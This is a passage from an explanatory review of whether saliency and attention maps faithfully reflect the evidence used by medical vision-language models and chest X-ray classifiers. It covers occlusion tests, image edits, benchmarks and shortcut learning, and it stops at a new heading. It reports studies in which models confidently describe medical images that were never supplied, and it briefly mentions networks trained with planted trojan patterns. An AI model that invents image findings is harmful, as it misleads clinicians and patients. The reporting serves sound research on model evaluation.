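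This default is reasonable because most findings are absent from most films. A model trained on radiologists' reports can therefore start from "no" and change its answer only when there is evidence of a finding. "No" is also a defensible answer to whether a cat photograph shows a pneumothorax. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a model that detects no evidence of disease from one that detects that the image isn't an X-ray.

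Removing the image and measuring the fall in accuracy is a risky way to judge image use, because the result depends on the model's default answer. A model that says "no" whenever the image is missing will score 90% on a test where 90 of 100 findings are absent and 10% on a test where 90 are present, although it behaves identically on both. The default can also depend on how the image is removed. With no image attached, Gemma declined every presence question, while Qwen said "yes" to 30.5% of them. Not every system defaults to "no". RAD-DINO's classifiers, which can't decline, said "yes" to 76.6% of the questions about noise and 84.0% of those about the cat.

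Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found the same default in five other open models, which all answered "no" when given a blank grey image. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax, although half of the films showed one. HuatuoGPT's explanations often described the lungs as well expanded, while Qwen's described the sign of a collapsed lung and then reported it as absent. On a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both models missed all 432, including the 144 largest.

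These two models correctly identified chest X-rays and ribcages, and a simple classifier trained on their internal numbers could detect a pneumothorax. The information had reached the models but did not change their answers. A map drawn from those numbers might therefore highlight the collapsed lung next to the words "no pneumothorax", and a reader could easily take it as a sign that the model had checked the right place.

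### Hiding the marked region

Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box on each of the 452 films that had one and counted how many correct answers changed. As a control, they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest.

| System | Changed when the marked region was hidden | Changed when a matched region was hidden |
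|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% |

The marked region mattered more than the matched one for all four, but most correct answers stayed correct without it. The models may have been relying on something else, or the film may have contained enough evidence outside the box. Suppose each lung adds 3 to a model's score for pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), a constant subtracts 2, and any total above zero produces a "yes". The total is 4, and hiding either lung leaves 1, so the answer remains "yes" even though both lungs contributed. A faithful map would highlight both. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box on the film, and the black rectangle covered only one of them.

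The two radiologists also read the films with regions hidden and were told to judge from what they could still see. One changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct on the full film, and the other changed 13.3%. On the same films, the three vision-language models changed 20.5% to 27.7%. By this measure, the models were no worse grounded in the image than the radiologists, whose own rates differed by a factor of almost three.

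Poor boxes explain part of the radiologists' low rates. One radiologist judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding. On those 50 films, the radiologists' rates rose to 62.2% and 24.4%, while the models' ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%. This is some evidence that the models depended less on the main location than the radiologist with the 62.2% rate did, although each radiologist's rate is based on only 45 answers.

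RAD-DINO is the hardest case to interpret, because it was the most accurate system and the least affected by hiding the region. It may combine evidence from across the film. But it also tends to answer "yes" on strange images, so a black rectangle may be unlikely to change its answer to "no", whatever the rectangle covers. The vision-language models have the opposite tendency, which could inflate their rates, and the matched region corrects for this only partly. Measuring how far the score falls would be more informative, since an answer can lose much of its support without changing. Before the region was hidden, RAD-DINO's average confidence was 91.2% for the answers that stayed the same and 68.7% for those that changed, as one would expect if the unchanged answers had more evidence than they needed.

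In all four systems, average confidence was lower for the answers that changed, so readers can't infer from high confidence that an answer depended on the marked region.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

Many models describe an image even when they haven't been given one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as one about the type of fracture visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often add when testing models, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

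When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it said "normal" or pointed out that the image was missing. The wording of the questions may explain why this differs from the default of "no". "Is a fracture present?" can be answered "no", whereas asking what type of fracture is present presupposes one, and asking for a diagnosis invites the model to name a disease. Sharma and colleagues' models also invented findings for missing X-rays. A report generator gets a similarly open request, so without an X-ray it may be more likely to invent findings than to default to "no". Lotfinia and colleagues tested only yes-or-no questions and note that models may use images differently when writing reports.

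Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard tests, three of them medical. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the images. On held-out questions, this model beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and it wrote explanations that resembled the real ones. It had learned patterns in how the test's questions and options were written, which don't help with a patient.

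To find questions that a model can answer without the image, developers usually tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 mostly did worse under that instruction than when it received the same question without being told that the image was missing. Screening a test this way will therefore miss some of those questions.

Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that its method eliminated answers to blank images. The model still sometimes answered when given a genuine scan of the right kind but not the one in question, and it sometimes refused valid images. For a hospital, answering from the wrong scan is more worrying than answering from a blank image, because a mix-up is likely to involve another patient's X-ray.

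### What happens with closed models

Lotfinia and colleagues did not test closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Their confidence analysis needed probabilities from inside the model. The swaps need only the model's answers, so anyone with access could run them on a closed model.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test using 175 questions from a medical journal's image challenges that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without them because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

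For 40 other questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They present the drop as a sign of brittleness, but the new score is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the pictures. A model that ignored them would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, because all its correct answers were now wrong.

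In the most recent study, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chest X-rays, colonoscopy, ultrasound, MRI and CT. They used software to erase each lesion and fill the gap with plausible tissue, which changes the image far less than substituting another patient's. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact.

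The models answered correctly on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with a lesion. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images. They never reported a lesion on a blank image, so their answers depended on the image, but often on something other than the lesion. Some erasures may have left traces of disease, but specialists judged 20 of the 36 erasures in one sample successful, and the models still reported the lesion in 43.3% of their answers about those 20. On ordinary lesion-free images, the models reported a finding only 9.0% to 30.9% of the time. A lesion's surroundings may therefore be enough to prompt a "yes", although the lesion-free colonoscopy images also showed different parts of the bowel.

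Gurram and colleagues trained their own small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in the same way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and answered correctly on 84.9% of the images with a lesion. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each showing the same patient with and without a polyp, it did no better than the model they started from. A version trained on both edited and unedited images did much better on such pairs from a hospital whose images it had never seen.

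## Whether the highlighted region is the one that matters

A model can use the film to reach its answer and still have a misleading attention map. The erasure experiments by Gurram and colleagues showed that an answer can depend on the image without depending on the lesion. Lotfinia and colleagues swapped whole films, a method that can't identify what else in the film the model used. To find out, researchers have to change one area at a time and measure how much the answer changes. They can then check whether the map is brightest in the areas that affect the answer most.

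### Hiding 256 patches in turn

Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with yes-or-no questions about films from PadChest, a Spanish collection in which radiologists have drawn boxes around findings. They divided each film into a 16 by 16 grid, covered one of the 256 patches with mid-grey, and recorded the effect

$$\delta_r=m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{patch }r\text{ hidden}},$$

where $m$ is the lead of the model's answer over the alternative. A positive effect means that the patch supported the answer, and a negative effect means that it counted against it. They ranked the patches by effect and by attention, and correlated the two rankings.

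On the four-region film from earlier, the attention weights were 0.06, 0.04, 0.79 and 0.11, and hiding each region in turn lowers the score by −1.5, −0.5, 4 and 0.5. The rankings disagree only about the order of the two upper regions, so the correlation is 0.8. The correlations for real models were nowhere near that:

| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Share of effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
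|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, some layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

For MedGemma and Qwen, the brighter patches mattered slightly less than the darker ones. LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray model, has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding a patch therefore changed very little, so the model's attention correlated with effects too small to matter. Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite the 0.5% in the table as evidence that LLaVA-Rad barely uses the image. That figure is weaker evidence than the 99.1%, because a share shows where the effect falls, not how large it is.

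MedGemma's answers depended on the marked region more than its attention suggested, so anyone who judged the model by its map would have thought worse of it than it deserved. Qwen has the opposite mismatch, with a fifth of its attention inside the box but hardly any of the effect. (Its grid was only 8 by 8, to save memory, so its shares aren't strictly comparable with the others.)

The fine-tuning was meant to make MedGemma answer reworded questions consistently. Fine-tuning all the layers also made the maps look far better to a radiologist, raising the hit rate of the model's attention on the CheXlocalize films from 7.2% to 42.9%. But the maps became no more faithful, as the correlation with effect on PadChest went from −0.098 to −0.168.

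A correlation near zero across all 256 patches doesn't prove, though, that the brightest few are the wrong ones. Suppose only eight patches matter, and a map gives those eight its highest values but orders the other 248 at random. That map would be ideal for a reader, yet its expected correlation is only about 0.09. Clearly negative correlations are harder to explain this way. When Sadanandan and Behzadan counted only the size of each effect, not its direction, attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients all scored between −0.18 and −0.28 on the three versions of MedGemma.

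Another test compared the brightest tenth of the patches with the radiologists' boxes. For the base MedGemma, average coverage was lowest for the true box, at 3.7%, compared with 4.2% for the same box shifted, 4.8% for a box of random size and 5.2% for a box placed far away. On CheXlocalize, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the marked region.

The result changes somewhat with the films. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, the three versions of MedGemma had correlations of 0.061, 0.061 and 0.053. On both collections, attention carries very little information about where the evidence is, and the results do not show that attention reliably points away from the evidence.

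CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays, gives no access to the attention between its words and the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan could test only its answers. They covered the region a radiologist had boxed, then a random region of the same size, and compared the effects. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, which could easily be chance. On VinDr-CXR it was 0.568 with a grey cover and 0.692 with a blur. CheXagent evidently relied on the boxed region in VinDr-CXR, but perhaps not in PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it relies on the region when the boxes match the style it learned from.

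### Keeping only the cases where the marked region matters

A map that misses the radiologist's box may still be faithful. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) remove much of this ambiguity by discarding every case in which they can't show that the box mattered. They started with 6,170 questions from ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, three collections with marked regions. Each question asks whether there is evidence of a finding, and the right answer is always "yes".

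A case must pass three filters. First, the model must answer "yes" to the original film. Second, the model must switch to "no" after RadEdit, an image-editing model for chest X-rays, redraws the marked region without the finding. Third, RadEdit redraws everything outside the marked region, in one version to remove the finding and in another to remove any abnormality, and the model must still answer "yes" to both. The third filter excludes models that change their answer after any edit.

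Six open models answered every question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Of the 37,020 direct answers, 1,880 (5.1%) passed, as did 2,060 (5.6%) of the reasoned answers. The answers that passed form a test set called MedGround-Bench. Accuracy was a poor predictor of which answers would pass. On ImaGenome, Gemma3-4B got 84.7% of the direct questions right and passed all the filters on 3.0%, while MedGemma-4B got 57.9% right and passed on 19.9%. Gemma may have been more inclined to say "yes", which was never penalised on these questions.

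Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing kinds of map, plus a new method of their own called MedFocus, on the cases that remained. They kept the brightest tenth of each map's non-zero values and drew boxes around the connected patches. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the marked region, and recall is the share of the marked region that the highlight covers. These are some of the averages for direct answers, in percent:

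| Method | ImaGenome: precision | ImaGenome: recall | ImaGenome: IoU | VinDr-CXR: IoU | PadChest-GR: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Attention from one selected head | 48 | 19 | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| Occlusion | 60 | 37 | 22 | 14 | 21 |
| Grad-CAM | 45 | 81 | 34 | 9 | 20 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39 | 100 | 39 | 8 | 23 |
| MedFocus | 65 | 80 | 54 | 15 | 33 |

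Gradient-weighted attention has the second-best overlap on ImaGenome, and its recall of about 100% explains why that means nothing. If the highlight $H$ contains the whole marked region $M$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|}=\frac{|M|}{|H|}=\text{precision}.$$

The two figures are equal, at 39% on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDr-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR. A highlight that contains practically every marked region, wherever the region lies, must cover nearly the whole film, so the 39% is roughly the share of the film that the marked regions in ImaGenome occupy. Drawing boxes may have made this worse, since a thin ring of bright patches around the edge of the film would produce one box around everything.

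Xiong and colleagues tested whether a better cut-off would improve some of the other methods, tuning it for each method and model on 144 separate questions. Average IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the selected attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. Gradient-weighted attention averaged 26.3% across the same 1,880 cases. Even with tuned cut-offs, these maps overlapped the marked regions only about as well as a highlight covering nearly the whole image.

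IoU is not quite the right measure here, however, because the filters establish only that the answer depended on something inside the marked region, not on all of it. A faithful map of one patch of consolidation would have a low IoU against a box around the whole lung, but its precision would be high. On ImaGenome, occlusion had a precision of 60%, compared with 39% for highlighting almost everything, so it did point towards the region that mattered. Rollout's precision was 13%, a poor result on either measure, since most of its highlighting fell outside a region on which the answer was known to depend.

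### Blacking out named parts of the chest

MedFocus replaces patches with 11 parts of the chest: the heart, the two lungs, the mediastinum and its upper part, and on each side the collarbone, the hilum (where vessels and airways enter the lung) and the lower corner of the lung. To find these parts on a new film, it starts from a normal film that already has them outlined. It treats brightness as material to be moved from the normal film to the new one, and looks for the cheapest plan:

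$$\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}T_{ij}+\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\mathbf 1\,\|\,\mu_{\text{normal}})+\lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T^{\top}\mathbf 1\,\|\,\mu_{\text{new}}).$$

$T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the squared distance between them. The last two terms penalise, but don't forbid, plans that don't match the brightness of each film. Some mismatch has to be allowed because an effusion adds white shadow that the normal film lacks. MedFocus labels the area where most of the left lung's material ends up as the left lung, and a segmentation model called MedSAM refines the outline.

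MedFocus then blacks out a box around each part $c$ and measures how much less probable the model's original words become:

$$\Delta_c=\sum_t\max\big(0,\ \log p_t-\log p_t^{(c)}\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of word $t$ with the full film and $p_t^{(c)}$ the probability with part $c$ blacked out. If the answer is just "yes", and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the left lung is blacked out, then $\Delta$ is about 1.1. MedFocus does the same for four pairs of parts, such as both lungs, and reports whichever part or pair has the largest $\Delta$. If no blackout brings the probability below 75% of its original value, MedFocus returns the whole film.

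MedFocus names the region as well as locating it, which makes its result easier to check than a coloured patch. It also had the best IoU on all three collections, but the comparison on ImaGenome favours it. The marked regions there are parts of the chest, and MedFocus takes both its list of parts and its outlined normal films from ImaGenome. It therefore chose among boxes that already had the right shape, while the other methods had to build such a box from patches.

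VinDr-CXR is a better test of whether MedFocus can locate a finding, because radiologists drew boxes around the findings in its images. MedFocus scored 14.9% there against 13.6% for plain occlusion, but occlusion had higher precision. For a nodule or mass, MedFocus highlighted most of a lung. Its lead was more convincing on PadChest-GR, where it scored 33.0% against 22.7% for the next-best method.

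On ImaGenome, it included the left lung in 75% of its answers and the right lung in 74%, so a method that always returned both lungs, regardless of the model, might also score well. Xiong and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their filters also favoured large regions. Questions with marks covering more than two parts of the chest made up 27.8% of the original ImaGenome questions but 44.7% of those that passed.

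The researchers also tested whether blacking out any large area would have had the same effect. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the selected part hidden and 0.57 with a box of the same size hidden elsewhere. Some of that gap is expected, because MedFocus had picked the part with the largest effect out of 15 candidates. But the gap is large enough to be good evidence that the choice reflects more than size.

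Xiong and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning encourages models to use anatomical evidence is less secure. It is based on MedFocus returning the whole film much less often when models wrote out their reasoning. But $\Delta$ adds up the falls in probability over every word and ignores the rises. If each of 29 words became 1% less probable, the total would pass the 75% threshold. Longer answers would therefore pass more often even if the models used the film in exactly the same way.

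### Redrawing the film to match a changed report

A report covers many findings, so it has no single answer to change. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cyclic Vision-Language Manipulator*, start from the report's text. Software reduces a generated report to a list of findings, chosen from 13, such as "cardiomegaly, atelectasis". An image generator learns to redraw the original film from this list. To explain "cardiomegaly", Fang and colleagues delete it from the list, redraw the film, and give the new film to the report generator. If the new report no longer mentions cardiomegaly, some difference between the two films was enough to remove the finding from the report.

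This is informative only if the rest of the film stays the same, so Fang and colleagues find a noise pattern from which the image generator can recreate the original film, then reuse it with the shortened list. They also train the image generator on the report generator's output instead of radiologists' reports. If a report generator wrongly associates a pacemaker with an enlarged heart, the redrawn film should lose the pacemaker, and the shortcut would be visible on the map.

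Two report generators were tested on 569 findings. With the specially trained image generator, the targeted finding disappeared from the new report 69.0% of the time for one report generator and 71.2% for the other. With an image generator trained on radiologists' reports, the rates were 65.5% and 70.3%. The special training therefore added little by this measure, although in a published example it left more of the film unchanged.

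These success rates lack a control. Redrawing a film alters it slightly everywhere, so a finding might have disappeared even if Fang and colleagues had redrawn the film from the full list. RadEdit's background edits in MedGround-Bench guard against a similar problem, as do Gurram and colleagues' edits away from the lesion. A successful redrawing also doesn't show that every change mattered, since one of several may have been enough.

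Human choices also affect the final map. The software blurs the difference between the films, discards small changes and draws frames around at most five areas, using settings that Fang and colleagues chose separately for each finding. For cardiomegaly, it also removes any frame outside the heart. A cardiomegaly map will therefore look sensible whatever the report generator used, and it could never highlight the pacemaker.

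### When the test is at fault

All these methods test a map by altering the image, and a model may react to the alteration itself as well as to the missing evidence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks can give the wrong label when a small part of a photograph is masked, whichever part it is. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the same problem in a transformer that reads brain MRI scans. The model correctly answered "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.

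Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute and doesn't change the model. They train a small linear layer to adjust the output scores so that answers on masked images match those on the originals. Because this layer receives only the scores, it can correct a general drift towards "healthy" but can't adjust for which patches are missing. The correction can't be used with some commercial services because they don't provide those scores.

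A grey square stands out more against the black background than against tissue of similar brightness, so it may disturb the model more there. This could change the rankings used by Sadanandan and Behzadan, which would be unaffected if the squares lowered the answer's lead by the same amount everywhere. Integrated gradients gives black areas almost no weight, so part of its negative correlation could come from the grey squares.

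*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that attended to annotations in the corner of the film. Covering the annotation with average grey increased attention to the lungs 7.8-fold, but attention to the corner also rose because the grey square itself attracted attention. When realistic texture was used instead of grey, attention to the corner fell on 158 of 200 films, and attention to the lungs rose only 1.34-fold on average.

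The choice of fill can decide whether a map seems to work at all. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, hid patches of breast MRI scans in order of brightness on the map, 5% at a time, and recorded the classifier's confidence. The area under the resulting curve is lower when confidence falls sooner, as it should if the map ranks the important patches first. They compared several maps with a random order:

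| What replaced the patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| The scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Nothing (patch excluded from attention) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The black was far darker than anything in the scans, and with it no map was much better than a random order. With the patches excluded from the transformer's attention, both maps in the table clearly beat it. Someone who had tried only black would have dismissed maps that contained real information. Poolpol and colleagues prefer exclusion because it adds nothing unnatural to the scan, but it requires access to the inside of a transformer. (HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, which doesn't contradict its proof, since the proof doesn't cover transformers.)

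Realistic editing avoids strange colours but may leave some of the disease in the image. If RadEdit fails as often as the software Gurram and colleagues used, the MedGround-Bench filters will have excluded many cases in which the model did rely on the marked region, so the 5% that passed does not estimate how often models use the right evidence.

Patch size also matters. On a film 35 cm wide, each of 16 columns is about 2.2 cm across. A small nodule fits inside one patch, so hiding that patch can't separate the nodule's effect from that of the rib or vessel beside it. A large effusion spans many patches, and hiding any one leaves plenty of fluid in view, so each patch appears to matter very little.

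The same thing happens when two separate regions each hold enough evidence, as with edema in both lungs. A map then scores worse for highlighting them. This may be common, since *AnswerMap* (2026) cites earlier work on vision-language models in which often no single attended region was necessary for the answer. Testing every pair of patches would take 32,640 runs per film. Xiong and colleagues partly avoid the problem by editing all the marked regions for a finding together, and MedFocus tests its four pairs. Poolpol and colleagues hid more and more patches, which also removes duplicate evidence eventually, but by then much of the scan is missing.

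MedGround-Bench also contains only findings that were present and that the model correctly reported, a limitation that better editing can't fix. Xiong and colleagues left out wrong answers because nobody knows in advance which region a map should highlight for them. But clinicians most need a faithful map in those cases, when the model has invented a finding or missed one.

### Classifiers and vision-language models

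Grad-CAM maps from two chest X-ray classifiers passed the tests, so Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the fault lies in the maps of vision-language models and not in the tests. The results differ less than this suggests, because the classifiers' maps passed by beating shuffled maps on location, and some of MedGemma's maps did too. DenseNet-121's maps hit the marked region 37.5% of the time, and 20.9% of the map fell inside it. The best figures for MedGemma were 51% and 21.4%.

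DenseNet-121 also passed a test that starts from an empty image and restores the brightest patches first. It scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. The gain of 0.024 was statistically solid but small, and the largest differences for the vision-language models reached the same size. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report a correlation between map and effect for either classifier, so it is unclear whether either would have passed the test that MedGemma failed.

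Other work supports a modest version of their claim, that maps from classifiers can contain information about which regions matter. When patches were excluded from the breast MRI classifier's attention, last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413, both well below the 0.512 for a random order. On chest X-rays, class activation maps and Grad-CAM followed the effects of hiding patches more closely than Qiu's PACE did. How much information the maps contain depends on the method and the network, and the MRI classifier was right only 57% of the time, so developers need to run the test on their own model.

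The evidence against attention maps is much stronger for vision-language models. On two collections, attention matched the effects of hiding image patches poorly, and attention rollout mostly highlighted the wrong area, even in cases chosen because the marked region mattered. All the maps came from open models with at most 12 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

The lesion still affected the models' answers in the study by Gurram and colleagues, although attention maps may be useless for showing this. Erasing the lesion made the nine commercial models answer "absent", or refer the case, 27 to 47 percentage points more often than the same edit elsewhere in the image. Instead of an attention map, a developer could show the clinician which regions change the answer when hidden. This is slower, but not prohibitively so. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, occlusion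 took 2.64 seconds per question and MedFocus took 1.65, compared with 0.43 for attention rollout.

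## Whether maps help people catch a model's errors

A map that poorly reflects the model's computation could still be worth showing if people who look at it catch more of the model's mistakes. Developers are in a much better position to catch them than clinicians, because they can compare many maps, alter an image and rerun the model.

Suppose a model relies on a hospital's marker for one in 20 of its positive outputs, and the map highlights the marker whenever it does. A developer who looks at 60 of these maps has a 95% chance of seeing the marker highlighted at least once, while a clinician who looks at one map has a 5% chance and may well dismiss the highlighting as a glitch.

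### Reading the hospital from the film

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network of the same design as CheXNet on X-rays from two US hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.733 on those from NIH alone and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone.

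A network can do better on a mixture than on either part if it can tell the parts apart. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of the NIH films. From these rates, roughly 92% of the pneumonia films in the mixture came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others. Now rank every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film without looking at any of them. A pneumonia film beats a film without pneumonia when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and films from the same hospital tie, which counts as half a win:

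$$\mathrm{AUC}\approx 0.92\times0.80+\tfrac12\,(0.92\times0.20+0.08\times0.80)=0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on the real test films, so anyone who knew where each film came from could have achieved much of the network's result.

Researchers trained a second network to identify which hospital a film came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. Its class activation maps were brightest in the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side.

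This is a real success for maps, but people often retell it inaccurately. Draelos and Carin, for example, write that the maps revealed what the pneumonia model used. In fact they came from the network that named hospitals, so they show where a film gives away its origin, and can't show whether the pneumonia model took advantage of it. Zech and colleagues established that with an experiment that needed no maps. They built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but divided the cases differently between the hospitals:

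| Pneumonia in the training films | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital a film came from predicted the disease, the model did much better on films from familiar hospitals and worse on films from Indiana, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise the hospital.

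The published maps also make the problem look smaller than it was. On average, 35.7 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues had to subtract each map's average to make the token stand out. A developer who saw only the resulting picture might paint over the tokens and assume the problem was fixed, although most of the film would still reveal the hospital.

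Zech and colleagues found another clue without using a map. A network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films with 100% accuracy. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the films themselves that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

### From a highlight to an experiment

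In 2020, developers of COVID-19 detectors made the same shortcut almost unavoidable by taking films with the disease from one source and films without it from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models this way to see what the models would learn. They used 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites, and negative films from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on films from hospitals in Spain.

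This time the maps came from the suspect models themselves. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark left and right and the arrows that authors had drawn on published films. They also highlighted the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues tested these suspicions by editing the films. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the film that received the marker typical of positive films and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top of the film also raised the odds, which suggests that the models had learned how patients were positioned at each source. Maps are most useful at this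 stage, because a developer can use them to choose which of the many possible edits to try first, but the evidence comes from the edits.

DeGrave and colleagues' results also weaken the proposal by Ghassemi and colleagues to rely on thorough validation instead of explanations, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on films from either collection. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a model could use sex as a cue and still pass a test at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their work supports using explanations in a developer's audit before release, when someone can follow up a strange highlight with an experiment, but it doesn't test whether clinicians benefit from a map beside each result.

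The choice of map can determine whether a developer notices a problem. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that, for a later COVID-19 model, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted sensible regions, such as the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same model highlighted similar regions, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the film. Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to show these separately. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers about 5 cm of a film 35 cm wide, which is enough to blur a tube into the lung beside it. But the finer maps could have highlighted the wires because they have sharp edges, as an edge detector would, so neither type of map shows for certain what the model used.

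### Cues that nobody has mentioned

Zech's and DeGrave's teams both had good reason to suspect their data before they drew any maps. Finding an error is harder for a developer who doesn't already suspect a particular flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models that verifiably relied on artefacts planted in the training images, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what the artefact was (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

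None of the three kinds of explanation tested, including maps, was effective. They did especially badly when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Maps also produced false alarms, where a model appeared to rely on an artefact but didn't. Developers can tolerate false alarms because they can remove the artefact and check whether the output changes, but clinicians can't easily do this.

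Researchers disagree about how widely this result applies. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score very different kinds of explanation on the same scale when the cue is unknown, and suggests, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective.

Even a visible cue can be hard to locate with a map. In another test, researchers trained networks with a trojan, a small pattern that changes the network's answer when added to an image. They compared 16 kinds of map with the pattern's true outline. Most came closer to the outline than an edge detector did, but all except Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion nearly always did worse than a blank map.

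Losing to a blank map is partly a result of the scoring method. Suppose the pattern covers 4 of 100 cells. The blank map is wrong about those 4 cells, for an average error of 0.04. A map that highlights all 4 at full strength and another 10 at half strength has an average error of 0.05, so it loses, although any developer would notice the pattern on it. Still, a map needs only to highlight one correct cell and nothing else to beat the blank map.

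### When the shortcut is in the lung

In all of these successes, the map highlighted an odd place. A shortcut inside the lung doesn't produce such a highlight, as Draelos and Carin warned with their example of compression artefacts. The hospital data suggest that such shortcuts are realistic. If nearly three-quarters of the film reveals which hospital it came from, a pneumonia model could identify the hospital from the lungs themselves.

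A chest tube is nearly as difficult a case because it runs into the same space as the air it drains. The radiologists who worked with Wollek and colleagues still learned from the maps that the model relied on tubes, and they said afterwards that this had helped them judge its strengths and weaknesses. But they had seen many films in a row, much as a developer would.

To detect shortcuts inside the lung, a developer needs methods that don't depend on an odd-looking highlight. One method is Zech and colleagues' resampling. Another is to save the same film with a different degree of compression and check whether the pneumonia score changes.

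### Why reader studies seem to disagree

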